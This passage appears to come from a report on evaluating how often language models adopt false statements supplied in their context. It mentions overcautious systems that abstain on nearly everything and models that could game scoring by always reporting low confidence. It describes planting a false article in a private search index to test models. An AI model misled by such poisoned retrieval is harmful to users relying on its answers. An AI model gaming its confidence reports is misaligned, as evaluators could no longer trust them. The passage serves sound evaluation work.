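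Experts should grade a random sample of the flipped answers for potential harm, without knowing which model produced them. Testers also need to decide in advance how to combine the ratings, because that choice made a large difference in the MedMisBench review.

Most of the studies tested a model alone, but people use products that may add instructions, search results, saved notes and a confidence filter. Any of these could raise or lower the flip rate. A developer should therefore put the false statement where it would enter in real use, such as in a document the search tool retrieves, and judge the answer the user receives.

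Shah and Ozgur's experiment shows how to do this safely. They added the false article to the search index for a single run and removed it before the next, so that one test couldn't affect another. They also recorded every search and every article the model opened, which helps show whether the model never found the truth or found it and rejected it. Developers should do the same in a private copy of the index. Publishing falsehoods on the open web to see which chatbots repeat them can mislead people, as the bixonimania hoax did.

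Shah and Ozgur graded the answers with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a language model they chose because all the models they tested came from OpenAI. A test with thousands of answers probably needs an automatic grader, but people should check a sample of its grades.

### Repeating the test

Ping and colleagues used open-weight models partly because providers of commercial models can change them without notice. An operator using a commercial model may therefore have test results for a version that no longer exists. Operators can avoid this by staying on one version where the provider allows it and repeating the test whenever the version changes.

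Results can also change when the model stays the same. In one of Dutta and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 7 of 46 conversations after adopting a falsehood. When they reran it with corrected settings, the model did so in 16 of 46. Randomness probably doesn't explain the difference, because repeated requests within the corrected run always produced identical answers. A new system prompt or output format is therefore also a reason to repeat the test, or at least a shorter version of it.

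### How many questions are enough

A small set of questions can give a badly misleading result. Ping and colleagues estimated how much the odds of adopting a false claim varied between questions and between models. When users challenged an answer, the odds were about 16 times the average for a question one standard deviation more vulnerable than average, and 5.6 times for a model one standard deviation more vulnerable. When the first question contained the false claim, the figures were 67 for questions and 3.2 for models.

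Suppose the average odds are 1 to 99, or 1%. For the vulnerable question, they are 16 to 99, or about 14%. For a question equally far from average in the other direction, they are 1 to 1,584, or about 0.06%. A test with 20 questions could easily include several vulnerable questions or none, so a difference in results might have nothing to do with the model. The figures for models are less certain than those for questions, because the study had 500 questions but only five models.

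The mix of questions matters for the same reason. The 45 questions out of 500 about how common a disease is and who is at risk had a rate of 16.6%, compared with about 3.5% for the rest. If half the questions had been of that type, the overall rate would have been about 10% instead of 4.65% with the same models. Supplying the verified answer reduced the rate for this type only to 13.7%. An operator should therefore choose questions in roughly the proportions that users ask them, and report the results for each type.

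NIST's *New Report* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a publication on this problem. According to a summary by Future Ethics, evaluators often confuse a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark with its accuracy on the wider set they represent. The publication recommends the kind of statistical model that Ping and colleagues used, which separates variation between questions from other variation. NIST tried this approach on 22 models and three popular benchmarks, and found that it also gave useful estimates of each question's difficulty.

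Asking the same questions again doesn't solve the problem. If q is the number of questions, r the number of times the testers ask each one and ρ the correlation between answers to the same question, the effective sample size is

Effective sample size = (q × r) / [1 + (r − 1) × ρ]

If an evaluation asks 30 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 300 / 8.2, or about 37. The 300 answers therefore provide only slightly more information than asking each question once. Repeats are still useful for measuring how often a model changes its answer by chance.

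Comparisons between models also need a shared set of questions. Dutta and colleagues' headline results suggest that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model adopts falsehoods at a rate 34.3 points lower than the 2-billion-parameter one. But the larger model answered many more questions correctly at the start, so it was tested on a different set of questions. On the 78 questions that all three Qwen models could answer, the difference was 44.9 points.

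### When a test finds no flips

A perfect result doesn't mean that the true flip rate is zero. Suppose a model really flips on 1% of questions. The chance that it gets through 300 independent questions without a single flip is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A developer who sees no flips in 300 questions can rule out a flip rate of 1% or more with about 95% confidence. A model with a rate of 0.5% would still get the same perfect result about 22% of the time. If 100,000 users each asked one question of this kind with a false statement attached, that model would give about 500 of them wrong answers because of flips.

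The same calculation gives a convenient rule for any number of questions. To find the highest rate p that still has a 5% chance of producing no flips in n questions, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For small p, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

Only questions that the model answers correctly on its own count towards n. With a clean accuracy of 75%, a developer would need to start with 400 questions to have 300 left. The rule applies to each condition separately. A test with 300 false claims from patients doesn't measure how the model responds to forged guidelines, which would need another 300. The questions also have to be independent. Three hundred questions about the same drug, each with a slight variation of the same false claim, could be closer to one test than to 300.

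### Scoring confident errors and abstentions

A test's scoring rule also affects which models do well. Ordinary accuracy gives zero to both a wrong answer and an abstention, so an unsure model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this encourages hallucination. Shah and Ozgur summarise the proposal as penalising confident errors, giving partial credit for abstention and measuring calibration.

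The following numbers are illustrative and not part of the proposal. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.2, and a wrong answer −3. With these scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. Three hypothetical systems each receive 100 questions that contain a false statement.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score |
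|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, never abstains | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | −60 |
| B, abstains when unsure | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 44 |
| C, always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 20 |

System A has the highest accuracy but the lowest score. That ranking seems right for drug doses, where 40 wrong answers could do far more harm than 45 referrals to a pharmacist. But system C also scores higher than system A without answering anything, and a system that refers nearly every ordinary question to a person is safe but not useful. The report should therefore include how often each system abstains on clean questions.

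This scheme penalises all errors equally, however confident the model was. It might seem simple to charge less for errors at low confidence, but a model could then protect itself by reporting low confidence every time. The Brier score, a standard measure, avoids this. If c is the reported confidence, the penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence costs 0.81, and one at 60% costs 0.36. But a right answer at 60% also costs 0.16, compared with 0.01 at 90%. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is

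p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

This is lowest when c equals p, so the best strategy is to report the true probability.

Scoring that encourages a model to abstain when it is unsure wouldn't prevent knowledge drift by itself, because a false statement can make the model confidently wrong. If developers use such scores in training, they should include questions with false context as well as questions without it. Otherwise a model could learn to be cautious about obscure facts but still be confident about whatever it has just read.

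### Setting a pass mark

No single pass mark would suit every use. More flips are acceptable in a tool that helps lawyers find old cases than in one that advises patients on doses, and a product that uses carefully checked documents will encounter fewer false statements. Operators can instead set a limit for each product by working backwards from the number of extra errors they would accept.

In the earlier estimate, the number of extra missed errors was N × e × a × f × p × m. If X is the largest acceptable number, the highest acceptable flip rate is

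f = X / (N × e × a × p × m)

Suppose a hospital would accept one extra missed error in 1,000 questions. With the earlier figures for the other terms, the limit is

f = 1 / (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.67) ≈ 2.1%

If only 1% of questions contained a false statement instead of 10%, the limit on the flip rate would be about 21%. A hospital that controlled its documents well could then use a model that is more easily misled, but it would need to keep checking that the share was still 1%. If the share rose back to 10%, a model with a flip rate of 21% would make ten times as many errors as the hospital had agreed to accept.

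The operator should set the flip-rate limit X before seeing the results, along with a minimum for correction acceptance so that a model can't pass by never changing its answers. The limit also determines how many questions the test needs. By the rule of three, showing that a flip rate is below 2.1% takes about 145 independent questions with no flips. If the model flips once, the number rises to about 230.
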